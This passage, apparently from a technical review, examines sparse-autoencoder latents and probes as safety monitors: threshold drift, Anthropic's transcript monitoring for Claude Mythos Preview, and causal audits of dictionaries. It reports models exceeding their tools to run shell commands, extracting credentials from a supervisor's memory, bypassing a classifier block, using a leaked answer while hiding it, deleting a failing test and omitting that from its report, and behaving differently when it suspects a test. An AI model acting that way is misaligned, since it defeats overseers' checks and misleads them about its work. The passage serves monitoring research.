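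A latent that passes these tests may still need a new threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested fixed thresholds on supervised probes for harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons, which covered 16 public updates, and fell by more than half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

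AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, too little to serve as a warning. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the prompts, so it stays the same if an update raises every score by the same amount, even though more of the harmless prompts then cross the threshold.

A fall in the false-alarm rate can be worse than a rise if the probe also misses more harmful prompts. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct, the false-alarm rate fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier value, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. Reviewers would have noticed only the drop in false alarms.

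Most of the large changes came from turning base models into chat models. The false-alarm rate doubled or halved in three of nine updates to models later in training, mostly chat models. Shire and Kim warn that the two groups also differed in data and prompt format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

The repair needs no new labels. The company scores its stored harmless prompts with the updated model and picks the threshold that again flags 1% of them. With 1,000 prompts, that threshold is close to the tenth-highest score. In the nine comparisons for which Shire and Kim report the repair's average result, it brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

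Nobody has run the same experiment on single latents. Setting a new threshold is likely to be more complicated for them, because a latent outputs zero on most text, while a linear probe gives every prompt a different score. If an update leaves the latent active on only 0.4% of harmless prompts, no threshold above zero can flag 1% of them. The new threshold controls only false alarms, so the company still has to measure recall on confirmed cases, as it would when validating a deception latent.

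## Anthropic's use of dictionary features to monitor Claude Mythos Preview

Most of the studies above tested latents on open models after release. Anthropic used latents while training Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited group of customers in April 2026. It described the work in the model's system card, the report on capabilities and safety tests it publishes with each major model. Its researchers mainly used latents to decide which training transcripts to read, and they checked many of their findings with other tools.

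### How the pipeline chose transcripts

The researchers trained an SAE on a snapshot, or checkpoint, of the model from post-training. Post-training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The SAE read one layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

The researchers chose latents by starting with a list of concepts that included unsafe behaviour, deception, distress, evaluation awareness (recognizing that a situation is a test) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended). An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for the concepts, and the researchers used these pairs to find matching latents. They also added latents they had noticed while studying individual transcripts. This method is sounder than searching labels for the word "deception", as DeLeeuw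 and colleagues did. But Anthropic does not report the chosen latents' recall on confirmed cases, so nobody outside the company can tell how much deception the latents missed.

During post-training, the researchers periodically sampled transcripts and recorded the highest activation of each chosen latent anywhere in the transcript. In the notation used earlier, their rule was roughly

flag the transcript if max z_j > Q_99(j)

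Here Q_99(j) is the 99th percentile of latent j's highest activations on a calibration set, a collection of transcripts used for reference.

A percentile threshold scales with a latent's activations, unlike the fixed threshold of 2.0 in the invented monitor. If a new dictionary doubles all of the latent's activations, the threshold doubles too, and the rule flags the same transcripts. But the rule also flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for every latent, however good or bad the latent is. If a pipeline monitored 50 latents that fired independently, it would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts. Long transcripts would also exceed the threshold more often than short ones, because they give a latent more chances to reach a high value.

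Much of the sorting therefore has to happen in the later steps. A second pipeline, built on Claude, grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which a latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. They filtered the rest for concerning behaviour and read the worst clusters themselves. This addresses the spy-novel problem that Templeton and colleagues described, though only after the latent has fired. Anthropic doesn't report how often the filter discarded a transcript that someone should have read.

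The researchers fixed some of the training problems they found this way, but they never used latent activations directly as a training signal. If they had penalized the model whenever a deception latent fired, the model might have learned to deceive without activating that latent, and the monitor would have stopped working.

### Three flagged episodes

Anthropic describes three of the many episodes from this pipeline. In one, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched for files about how its work would be scored. The model eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model had to complete a task in a web browser and decided that its tools weren't sufficient. It used the computer's application finder to run shell commands, while latents for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" fired.

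The commands in both transcripts show what the model did, whatever the latents respond to. A mislabeled latent would therefore waste some of a reviewer's time but wouldn't lead to a false conclusion about the search for grading files. Retraining the dictionary wouldn't undo these findings either, but it could change which transcripts reviewers see, and they may never see an episode if no latent flags it.

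The third episode relies more on the dictionary. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training task had left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. A latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while the model considered doing this, and the researchers worried that rewarding the episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral. That worry depends on the label being accurate. If the latent also fires on apologies for technical failures, for instance, the episode may be harmless.

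### Checks with other tools

To examine individual transcripts more closely, the researchers often combined latents with an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of Mythos Preview that they trained to take the activation at one token as input and write a short description of its content. Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 called a similar tool an "activation oracle". Unlike an SAE, a verbalizer has no fixed list of latents, so it can describe concepts that are missing from the dictionary, but it can also invent details.

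In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. After searching several places for tokens, it tried to extract them from the live memory of the program supervising its session. A latent for security risks and data leaks fired when the model first inspected that program, and fired more strongly during the memory scan. The verbalizer described the activity as an attempt to extract secrets. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its actions as possibly unsafe, but that neither tool clearly showed that the model knew they were wrong.

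In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed with the block, then wrote the script so that the user could add the flag later. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the text mentioned none of these. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate, so an engineer who saw only the latents' labels might have mistakenly reported an intention to deceive. The researchers concluded that the latents tracked the act of getting around a check, rather than a belief that doing so was wrong.

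In a third transcript, the researchers had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning latents were active when it wrote the search, so that step serves as a rough control. Once it had seen the answer, latents for cheating and for possessing privileged information fired strongly. The model submitted the leaked value and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion.

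The change in activation within one transcript is better evidence than a single high activation, because the task and the setting stayed the same. But the earlier text isn't a matched control, because the later text also contained the answer and the model's reasoning about what to do with it. A careful reader could have found this case without a dictionary, since the model wrote that its interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

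Latents are most useful when, as in these cases, they point people to passages to examine by other means. Those means are not fully independent, though. The verbalizer is a version of the same model, it reads activations from the same text, and Claude helped sort the flagged transcripts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises this concern about a later card, arguing that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions.

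Anthropic gave such work modest weight when it assessed the model's risks. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which appeared with Mythos Preview, says the company is "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of white-box investigation it had done on recent models. White-box methods use a model's internals as well as its output.

### The grader that no latent detected

The dictionary failed most clearly on a coding task. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test that had passed before. The model then deleted the file containing that test, reasoning that deleting a file is different from modifying it. It reported that all five target tests passed and didn't mention the deletion.

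The model never wrote about grading, but the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned it on roughly 10% of the tokens, with phrases such as "grading will check this" and a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. A latent related to self-aware rule-breaking fired during the deletion, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. They were inclined to trust the verbalizer because it mentioned grading so often, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned a latent for grader awareness.

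A dictionary can fail to show a concept for other reasons, as the example of the silent deception latents showed. Anthropic doesn't describe a test that would tell the possible reasons apart, such as training a larger SAE or comparing probes trained on the latents with probes trained on the raw activations.

The verbalizer's 10% also needs careful interpretation, because all of it comes from one transcript. The system prompt stated that most of the model's reward came from making the failing tests pass, so the verbalizer may have repeated a topic from the prompt at many tokens. Running the same task without that sentence would help show whether it did. The researchers also didn't test whether any awareness of a grader influenced the deletion.

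Anthropic is more cautious about such descriptions in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June. There, the verbalizer is part of a system called a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer's output alone indicates that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. By that standard, the deleted-tests transcript shows only an association with grading on about 10% of tokens.

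This case also shows how a dictionary can distort a count. If the researchers had counted grader awareness with latents alone, they would have missed this transcript. With a larger dictionary that included the missing latent, they might have counted it, and the reported rate would have risen even though neither the model nor the transcript had changed.

### Steering one latent in two directions

The researchers also tested what some latents do by steering the model with them. They sampled many continuations of the transcript in which the model searched for credentials, while steering with the "unsafe and risky code" latent at different strengths.

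Both subtracting and adding the latent's direction reduced the credential hunting. When the researchers subtracted it, the model didn't consider inspecting the supervising program and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they added a moderate amount, the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. An engineer who ran only one of these tests would conclude either that the latent promotes credential hunting or that it prevents it, depending on the test.

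Anthropic suggests that the latent makes the risky idea more prominent at low strength, but that its negative associations lead the model to refuse at higher strength. In some other settings, moderate amplification did make the bad action more common. To support this explanation, the researchers compared the latent with emotion vectors, which are directions they had derived from stories about characters feeling each emotion. The ten most similar vectors were all negative and high in arousal, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged".

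The support is suggestive at best. The top three vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the latent (an angle of about 83 degrees). That is probably more than chance would produce in a large model, but most of the latent's direction is unrelated to these emotions.

A monitor that flags high activations of this latent could therefore catch both a model that is about to do something dangerous and a model that is about to refuse. People can easily tell these apart by reading the transcript, but an automatic count of "unsafe coding" would include both cases and might even rise if the model became more careful.

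Some of the best predictors of destructive actions had labels unrelated to destruction, so a company that chose its vectors by searching for "deletion" would have missed them. The researchers collected coding sessions in which the model had done something hard to reverse, such as deleting files without permission. They cut each transcript just before the action and steered the model as it continued. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often, while vectors for frustration, paranoia and careful thinking had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought.

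### Changes during post-training

The researchers also ran into difficulty when they tried to explain how post-training had changed the model's behaviour. They gave the pretrained model and the final version transcripts that stopped just before a bad action, and had each model continue them. The final version cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often than the pretrained model, but engaged in deception and destructive actions slightly less often.

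The researchers couldn't trace these changes to particular latents. The causal effects of individual latents often changed over the course of post-training, and a latent's effect didn't clearly correlate with how much its activation rose or fell. If a latent encourages cheating at one checkpoint and discourages it at a later one, a doubling of its activation means something different at each checkpoint. Simpler methods sometimes worked better. The researchers searched the training data for key phrases and commands and found examples that had directly rewarded some of the unwanted behaviour.

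Galichin and colleagues used a fixed dictionary and found drift in when its latents fired. Here, the same latent at the same strength can also have a different effect on what the model does next, so a monitor validated causally at the start of post-training would need the same tests again at the end.

Anthropic doesn't specify which model it ran the transcripts through, so it's unclear how far this affected the monitoring pipeline. The SAE came from one snapshot, but the transcripts came from different points in post-training. If the researchers ran every transcript through the snapshot, each latent kept its meaning, but the activations for later transcripts weren't those of the model that wrote them. If they ran each transcript through the model that wrote it, the activations were that model's own, but the meanings of the latents could have drifted.

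The analyses also used different versions of Mythos Preview, so the behaviour they describe may not represent the version that customers received.

| Analysis | Version of the model |
|---|---|
| Training the SAE | One snapshot from post-training |
| Training the verbalizer | An earlier version |
| Credential hunting and steering | Earlier versions |
| Covering up wrongdoing | Earlier versions; not observed in the final one |
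| Suppressing evaluation awareness | An early version |
| Behaviour before and after post-training | The pretrained model and the final version |

### How Anthropic measured evaluation awareness

If a model behaves well only because it represents its situation as a test, safety tests will make it look better than it is. The researchers therefore estimated how often Mythos Preview represented its situation this way without saying so. They used transcripts of automated audits, in which another model plays out risky scenarios with the model under test, and removed transcripts that openly mentioned testing or monitoring.

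To get the estimate, the researchers applied the verbalizer to the token just before each of the model's turns and had a language model grade the descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness. In 83.0% of turns, neither the descriptions nor the model's own text showed any sign of it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and the remaining 7.6% showed awareness, most of it unspoken. As a control, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own coding sessions and found unspoken awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%. The control covers mostly routine work, though, and Anthropic notes that false signs of awareness could be more frequent in real, higher-stakes situations.

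The researchers also built a contrastive probe, a direction computed by subtracting the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on similar prompts that described a test. Its results were noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. Both methods flagged all four examples in the card, which makes each example more convincing but is little evidence of whether the 7.6% figure is accurate.

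To see whether awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed three other contrastive directions, for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more often with human misuse, but it remained less common than in unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

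### Comparing the figures with later cards

Anthropic's monitoring tools have changed from one system card to the next. For Opus 4.6, in February, the company "experimented" with SAE latents as one of several practical tools. For Mythos Preview, in April, it used them to screen samples of training transcripts at scale for the first time. The Opus 4.7 card, published later that month, also has a section on white-box analyses and refers to the Mythos Preview method. By June, for Mythos 5, Anthropic was using trained probes to flag transcripts, and it ran them on every transcript during most of post-training. Another Claude model then investigated the concerning transcripts, mainly with the natural language autoencoder.

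The probes for Mythos 5 cover many of the same subjects as the earlier latents, including dishonesty, reward hacking and evaluation awareness, but they are different detectors. Their names can also be misleading. A probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model copied a reference solution from a project's history and presented the result as its own engineering. As with the latents, the misleading name did little harm because an investigator examined the transcript afterwards.

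Mythos 5 could have a longer list of incidents than Mythos Preview without behaving worse. If both models did something alarming once in 100,000 transcripts, a sample of 10,000 would include a case only about 10% of the time, while full coverage of a million transcripts would include about ten cases.

Several cards give numbers for evaluation awareness, but the numbers aren't all comparable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, also from June, reports that the model openly speculated about being in a test in about 6% of audit transcripts. The 7.6% figure for Mythos Preview is slightly higher, but it measures something different.

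| Figure | Model | Counted in | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | Mythos Preview | Turns in filtered audits | Verbalizer descriptions and the model's own text |
| About 29% | Mythos Preview | Conversations in the same audits | Awareness that the model did not express |
| About 6% | Sonnet 5 | Audit transcripts | The model's own text only |

In the first two rows, the same set of audits for one model gives 7.6% if we count turns and about 29% if we count conversations. If we count whole investigations, which can contain several conversations, more than half show some unspoken awareness, partly because some end with an open discussion of the test.

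For Sonnet 5's unspoken awareness, Anthropic reports an AUROC for separating audit transcripts from real ones, rather than a rate. To score each transcript, the researchers sampled 300 tokens from the model's turns, took the highest value of each of three contrastive probes, and averaged the three values. They also asked the model to rate how likely each transcript was to be a test.

The two methods gave different results even within that card. The model's ratings could distinguish audits based on real coding sessions from the sessions themselves, but the probes couldn't. The ratings couldn't identify invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment. Both methods worked best on fully simulated scenarios.

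Comparisons are more informative when Anthropic applies the same method to two models. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic finds that Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 are about equally aware according to the probes, but Sonnet 5 is less aware according to its own ratings.

### What an outsider could repeat

To repeat the monitoring of Mythos Preview, an outsider would need the same five components as the invented monitor, plus the transcripts. Anthropic published a partial description of each component.

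| Component | What the card contains |
|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | "A model snapshot from post-training", without weights |
| Layer | About two thirds of the way through the model |
| Dictionary | Neither the SAE nor its size |
| Latents | Labels for some, with example texts and their effects on output |
| Threshold | The 99th percentile, without the calibration set |

The card also lists only some of the concepts and doesn't include the contrasting texts that the researchers used to find latents. It gives no totals for the transcripts they sampled, flagged or discarded. So outsiders can't repeat the monitoring, even with a new dictionary, because training one requires the model's activations. Anyone can still read the published excerpts and judge whether the model's actions were as bad as the researchers thought.

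Outsiders could test Anthropic's method on an open model, but this wouldn't show whether Mythos Preview manipulated, concealed or suspected anything. They could take an open chat model with a public dictionary, such as one from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, use contrasting texts to choose latents, and apply the same percentile rule. They could also build a probe for any open model from the one complete pair of prompts that Anthropic printed in the Sonnet 5 card. One prompt describes the assistant as undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the other describes it as having a conversation.

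Anthropic could make its findings easier to check without releasing the weights. Its researchers could train a second SAE on the same snapshot with a new seed, use the same texts to choose latents, and report how many transcripts both dictionaries flag out of all those flagged. They could also publish each latent's recall on confirmed cases and the share of flagged transcripts that reviewers judged concerning.

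Anthropic redacted parts of its risk report on Mythos Preview to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets. It gave the full text to an internal stress-testing team and said that some external reviewers would receive it too. But those reviewers would also need the model, the dictionary and the transcripts to rerun the monitor.

Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual independent audits starting in 2028. To check a latent-based finding in such an audit, an auditor would need the developer to preserve the snapshot, SAE, latent indices, calibration set and transcripts, and to provide access to them.

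## A causal audit repeated on a retrained dictionary

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's monitor, but anyone can rebuild the dictionaries audited in *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders* (mohamed_bal, 2026), because the code is public and the model is tiny. Bal, an independent researcher, tested whether a latent that points in the direction of a known feature also fires when that feature is present, then retrained the dictionaries and repeated the test.

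### Removal and steering in a toy model

The toy model takes 32 numbers, called features, compresses them into a shorter vector h, and then estimates them from h. Each feature has its own direction, which Bal could read from the model's weights, whereas nobody knows the true feature directions in a real language model. Twenty-two of the 32 features had directions clear enough to test.

Bal trained TopK dictionaries of 128 latents on h. A good one allowed four active latents per input (k = 4), and a deliberately degraded one allowed 13. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found in toy models that too high a k damages a dictionary by producing latents that each mix several features, and that too low a k does the same.

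Reconstruction error did not reveal the problem. The degraded dictionary's error was about one thirty-fourth of the good one's, yet only 11% of the 22 features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, compared with all 22 in the good dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar gap on synthetic data, where three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

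For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent with the most similar decoder column and applied two kinds of causal validation. In the removal test, only that feature was on, and Bal set the latent to zero and measured how far the feature's output fell. In the steering test, the feature was off, and Bal forced the latent on and measured how far the output rose. Both results are ratios:

specificity = change in the feature's output / average change in the other features' outputs

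A specificity of 1 means that the intervention affected the intended feature no more than the others. In the good dictionary, the median specificity was 169 for removal and 150 for steering. In the degraded one, it was exactly zero for removal and 21 for steering.

The result was zero because, for 17 of the 22 features, the matched latent did not fire on any of 500 inputs that contained the feature, so setting it to zero changed nothing. Bal calls such matches "causally inert" and found two of them in the good dictionary. Since a specificity of zero could also mean that a latent fired but had no effect, Bal's software reports the latent's firing rate alongside every ratio.

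The post's subtitle overstates the finding by calling the 17 features "recovered". Few features in the degraded dictionary reached 0.90, and Bal names only one silent match above it, at 0.92. Most of the other silent latents were poor matches that an engineer applying the 0.90 rule would have rejected. The two silent latents in the good dictionary are more worrying, because their cosine similarities were above 0.9999.

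### How a latent can match a feature and never fire

Bal matched latents by their decoder columns alone, but the encoder determines whether a latent fires. The near-perfect silent matches came from pairs of features with opposite directions. A toy model can store feature A along a direction d and feature B along −d, because the two are rarely active together and a ReLU at the output sets negative values to zero. As an example, suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) and a latent has no biases and an encoder row and decoder column both equal to d.

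| Input | h | Encoder score | Activation after ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is on | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Only B is on | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The decoder column has a cosine of 1 with A's direction and −1 with B's. Bal's matching, like PW-MCC, ignores the cosine's sign, so this latent counts as a perfect match for both features. In the retrained good dictionary, latent 78 had a cosine of −0.9997 with feature 8's direction, but it fired on every input that contained feature 1 and on none that contained feature 8.

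Bal concludes that the dictionary had learned one latent for each shared line, and that better training would only bring the cosine closer to −1. But a search that ignores the sign can't distinguish a latent along d from one along −d. If the dictionary contained both, the search might have picked the wrong one for feature 8 by a margin in the fourth decimal place. A third line, shared by features 2 and 4, produced a silent match in the degraded dictionary but none among the good dictionary's 22, which suggests that the good dictionary had a separate latent for each direction along that line.

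Separate latents for the two sides are common in real models, at least among latents that fire often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Many came in pairs whose encoder rows and decoder columns were nearly opposite. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that the best dictionary with nonnegative activations uses two opposite latents for a dense variable but only one for a sparse variable. A deception latent should fire far less often than the latents in those pairs, so it may not have an opposite partner.

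Engineers looking for the successor of latent 4,817 can avoid this trap by keeping the sign of each cosine and accepting only positive ones. The SAE design in *AbsTopK* (2025) can also help. It keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, so one latent can be active at +1 for A and at −1 for B. A monitor would then have to check the sign of the activation as well as its size.

In the degraded dictionary, latents also failed to activate because other latents ranked higher and filled the 13 places. This can't be seen from the directions alone, but running the encoder on inputs that contain the feature reveals it and takes almost no compute. The same check also detects absorption.

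### Latents that steer but do not detect

A latent that points in the opposite direction to a feature cannot detect that feature, but intervening on the latent can still change it. In the worked example, an engineer who forces the latent to −1, a value the encoder can never produce, writes −d into the reconstruction, and feature B's output rises. Bal did this with latent 78, and feature 8 rose with a specificity of 310, one of the highest values in the audit. Removing the same latent had no effect on feature 8 because the latent was already at zero. All five silent matches of this kind, across the two retrained dictionaries, behaved the same way.

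A steering test doesn't show that a monitor works. Suppose candour and deception are at opposite ends of one direction, and latent 4,817 fires on candour. If engineers subtract the latent's direction and the model starts to lie, they have shown that the latent can control deception. But a monitor that flags high activations of the latent would miss every lie and flag honest replies.

The split between detecting and steering is less extreme in language models. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, took 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and listed the 20 words each latent's direction most promotes. An input score measured how often the latent fired most strongly on those words, and an output score measured how much amplifying the latent made the model produce them. Few latents scored high on both. Latent 9508 in layer 8 fired on variants of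 "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but strong amplification only made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 with an input score of zero could make the model write fluently about hair.

However, a latent with a low input score may still detect something. The hair latent, for example, might fire reliably just before the word appears. Arad and colleagues show that the text that activates a latent is often a poor guide to what it makes the model write. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives an example closer to safety. Some latents were labeled as AI self-disclaimers based on the texts where they fired most strongly, but amplifying them produced a contemplative voice in Qwen3-1.7B and a collective "we" in Gemma 2 2B.

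Removal tests can miss a latent's link to behaviour. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that removing a single latent rarely changed behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to, because other latents carried the same information and the model could recover it from other tokens. Bal's toy model has no other tokens, so removal works much better there than it would in a chat model.

Bal recommends a removal test for every latent that a monitor relies on, which is more than detection requires. The essential test for a monitor is behavioural validation. A removal test shows whether the signal also affects what the model does.

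### What changed after retraining

Bal later retrained both dictionaries with the same settings, but made the software run every calculation in a fixed order. The new weights differed from the old ones, so this was a replication in the terms used here.

| | Good, first audit | Good, retrained | Degraded, first audit | Degraded, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a match at 0.90 or above | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 | About 11% | 18 of 22 |
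| Silent matches | 2 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Median removal specificity | 169 | 134 | 0 | 68 |
| Median steering specificity | 150 | 38 | 21 | 17 |

Bal reads the result as a robustness check that the main claim passed. The claim that a silent latent can have a near-perfect cosine did hold in both dictionaries. The two silent matches in the good dictionary had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998 in absolute value, and the three in the degraded one ranged from 0.986 to 0.9995.

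The contrast between the dictionaries replicated much less well. The first audit counted all 22 best matches, while the second counted only those at 0.90 or above, so 17 silent matches of 22 and 3 of 18 are not directly comparable. But even if all four matches below 0.90 were also silent, the retrained dictionary would have had seven silent matches instead of 17. The difference between 3 of 18 and 2 of 22 is small enough to be chance. All five silent matches in this comparison came from opposite directions, and none came from lost TopK competitions, which Bal considers the main cause of the original 17.

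Cosine similarity was still a better guide to removal effects in the good dictionary. Among latents that fired, its correlation with the logarithm of removal specificity was 0.86, compared with 0.47 in the degraded dictionary. The measure was weakest on the dictionary that most needed checking, though each correlation rests on about 20 latents. Each retrained version also used only one seed, which is too few to estimate how much removal effects vary between seeds.

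### The same audit on GPT-2

Bal also tried the procedure on a public dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2. There were no known features to test against, so Bal wrote eight sentences about each of 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and glassblowing, and eight without the concept. Bal used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the concept's direction. Because such directions are rough, Bal lowered the cosine requirement from 0.90 to 0.50.

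Even then, only seven of the 83 concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched latents was silent. That is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 58%. Silence is also harder to establish with eight sentences than with 500 inputs, because a latent that fires on 31% of sentences about a concept would stay silent on all eight about 5% of the time. Bal also recorded only the last token of each sentence, so a latent that fired earlier would still count as silent.

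The effects were far weaker than in the toy model. Median removal specificity was 1.63, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.34, so these latents may have influenced their own concepts no more than other concepts. One latent, number 14149, was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It may mix many topics, or the rough directions may share a component unrelated to their subjects. Bal leaves the question open and doesn't treat the 14% as comparable to the toy results.

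### Two levels of reproducibility

Bal wanted two runs of the audit to produce byte-identical result files. The files differed at first because each recorded how long its run took, and then because the software added numbers in different orders. A computer rounds after every addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 in standard double precision, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Bal fixed the order by using one processor thread and switching off a faster version of the training algorithm.

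Three runs on the same Linux set-up then matched exactly, but Windows runs never did. The Linux and Windows builds of PyTorch 2.13.0, the library used to train the dictionaries, use different compilers and mathematical libraries, which round differently. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that results may differ between releases, platforms and processor types, even with identical seeds.

On Linux, the degraded dictionary had 18 matches at 0.90 or above, three of them silent. On Windows, it had 19 matches, four of them silent. The extra match was a latent with a cosine of 0.924, whose score for its feature was close to the TopK cutoff. Bal attributes the change to rounding near the cutoff and near the 0.90 requirement. Since 0.924 is well above 0.90, the rounding differences probably also grew during training. If a tiny difference decides which latent gets the last of the 13 TopK places,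 the next training update changes different weights. The good dictionary's counts were the same on both systems.

Bal therefore makes two separate claims about reproducibility.

| Claim | Where it holds | What has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | One pinned set-up: Ubuntu 24.04 with the CPU build of PyTorch 2.13.0 | A cryptographic fingerprint of every result file |
| Agreement within tolerance | Any platform | Every number to within 0.01%, and counts that depend on near-ties to within one |

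The software checks both claims automatically. Bal tested the checks by corrupting a result on purpose and confirming that they failed.

Neither claim covers another seed, so an auditor who gets identical bytes has repeated the audit without replicating it.

### Pinning versions and validating again

Bal advises tying each dictionary to the exact model checkpoint and the kind of data used to validate it. For the invented monitor, the record would contain fingerprints of the checkpoint and of dictionary A's file, along with the layer, index, threshold and flagging rule. It would also need to include the activation scaling, hardware, operating system and exact version of every library.

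Recording a library's name without its version is not enough. Versions 6.0.0, 6.1.0, 6.2.0 and 6.3.0 of the widely used SAE library SAELens came out between 14 and 18 July 2025, according to the release list on piwheels' *sae-lens* page. Updates can also remove a safeguard. Version 2.1.0 dropped a setting that forces deterministic calculations because it caused errors on graphics processors, according to a changelog on Safety's *Sae-lens* page.

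The company should also store a set of reference texts with their expected activations. Before each audit, engineers run these texts and compare the results with the stored values. In the pinned set-up, the activations should match exactly. On another machine, a tolerance of 0.01% around the threshold would cover peaks from 1.9998 to 2.0002, and someone should read any reply in that range. This is not enough for a TopK dictionary, because rounding near the cutoff can turn an activation of 2.3 into zero. The engineers would also have to record how close latent 4,817 came to falling below the cutoff.

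Bal's tolerance of one count suits an audit of 22 features. If the original audit flagged 212 of 10,000 replies and a rerun on another machine flags 214, the auditor should look at the replies that changed before deciding whether the difference matters.

Retraining invalidates both the old reference activations and the old validation. Bal advises retesting each latent for its intended use, so a monitor needs new evidence that it detects its concept, and a steering tool needs new evidence that it changes the output. Bal would also use latents only to send text for closer review, and never let a latent's activation or inactivity trigger an automatic action.

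If a company retrains the dictionary and updates the model at the same time, a further control can help explain a changed result. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous set of research files, proposes retraining the original dictionary with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged model. Any change in the result with this control dictionary comes from retraining alone. Suppose the monitor's recall falls from 90% to 70% after both updates. If recall with the control dictionary is 75%, retraining alone can explain most of the loss, and the company has little reason to conclude that its new model represents deception differently.

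## Replacing a dictionary while keeping its monitors

A company with a working monitor may want a new dictionary that reconstructs the model's activations better or fits an updated model. Its engineers can search the new dictionary for the latent they were watching, train the new dictionary to resemble the old one, or keep running the monitor on a fixed reference dictionary. None of these guarantees that the monitor will still catch the same lies, so the company also needs to test the new monitor against the old one.

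### Finding the old latent by its direction

The simplest way to find a match for latent 4,817 is nearest-cosine matching, which picks the latent in the new dictionary, B, whose decoder column is closest in direction to that of 4,817. This can match several old latents to the same new one. One-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm prevents this, but it maximizes the total cosine across all pairs, so an individual latent may not get its closest match.

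A better total can be worse for one monitor. Suppose two old latents have these cosines with two new ones:

| | New latent P | New latent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Old latent 4,817 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Old latent 602 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

Nearest-cosine matching gives P to both old latents. One-to-one matching chooses the assignment with the highest total cosine similarity. Giving P to the monitor's latent totals 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20, while giving it to latent 602 totals 0.85 + 0.88 = 1.73, so latent 602 gets P and the monitor gets its second-best candidate.

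Such conflicts seem to be rare between dictionaries of equal size, where Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches from both methods. Engineers who need to move only a few latents can avoid the problem by listing the ten nearest candidates for each and testing them all.

A close direction is not enough, though. As Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, two latents can have identical decoder columns and never fire on the same input, or perpendicular columns and always fire together, even if both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. They therefore also compare activations:

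q = E[z_j z′_k] / √(E[z_j²] E[z′_k²])

Here z_j is the activation of old latent j, z′_k is the activation of new latent k, and E is the average over the same text. The similarity q is 1 if the two latents fire on the same tokens in constant proportion, and 0 if they never fire together.

### Dividing one latent among several

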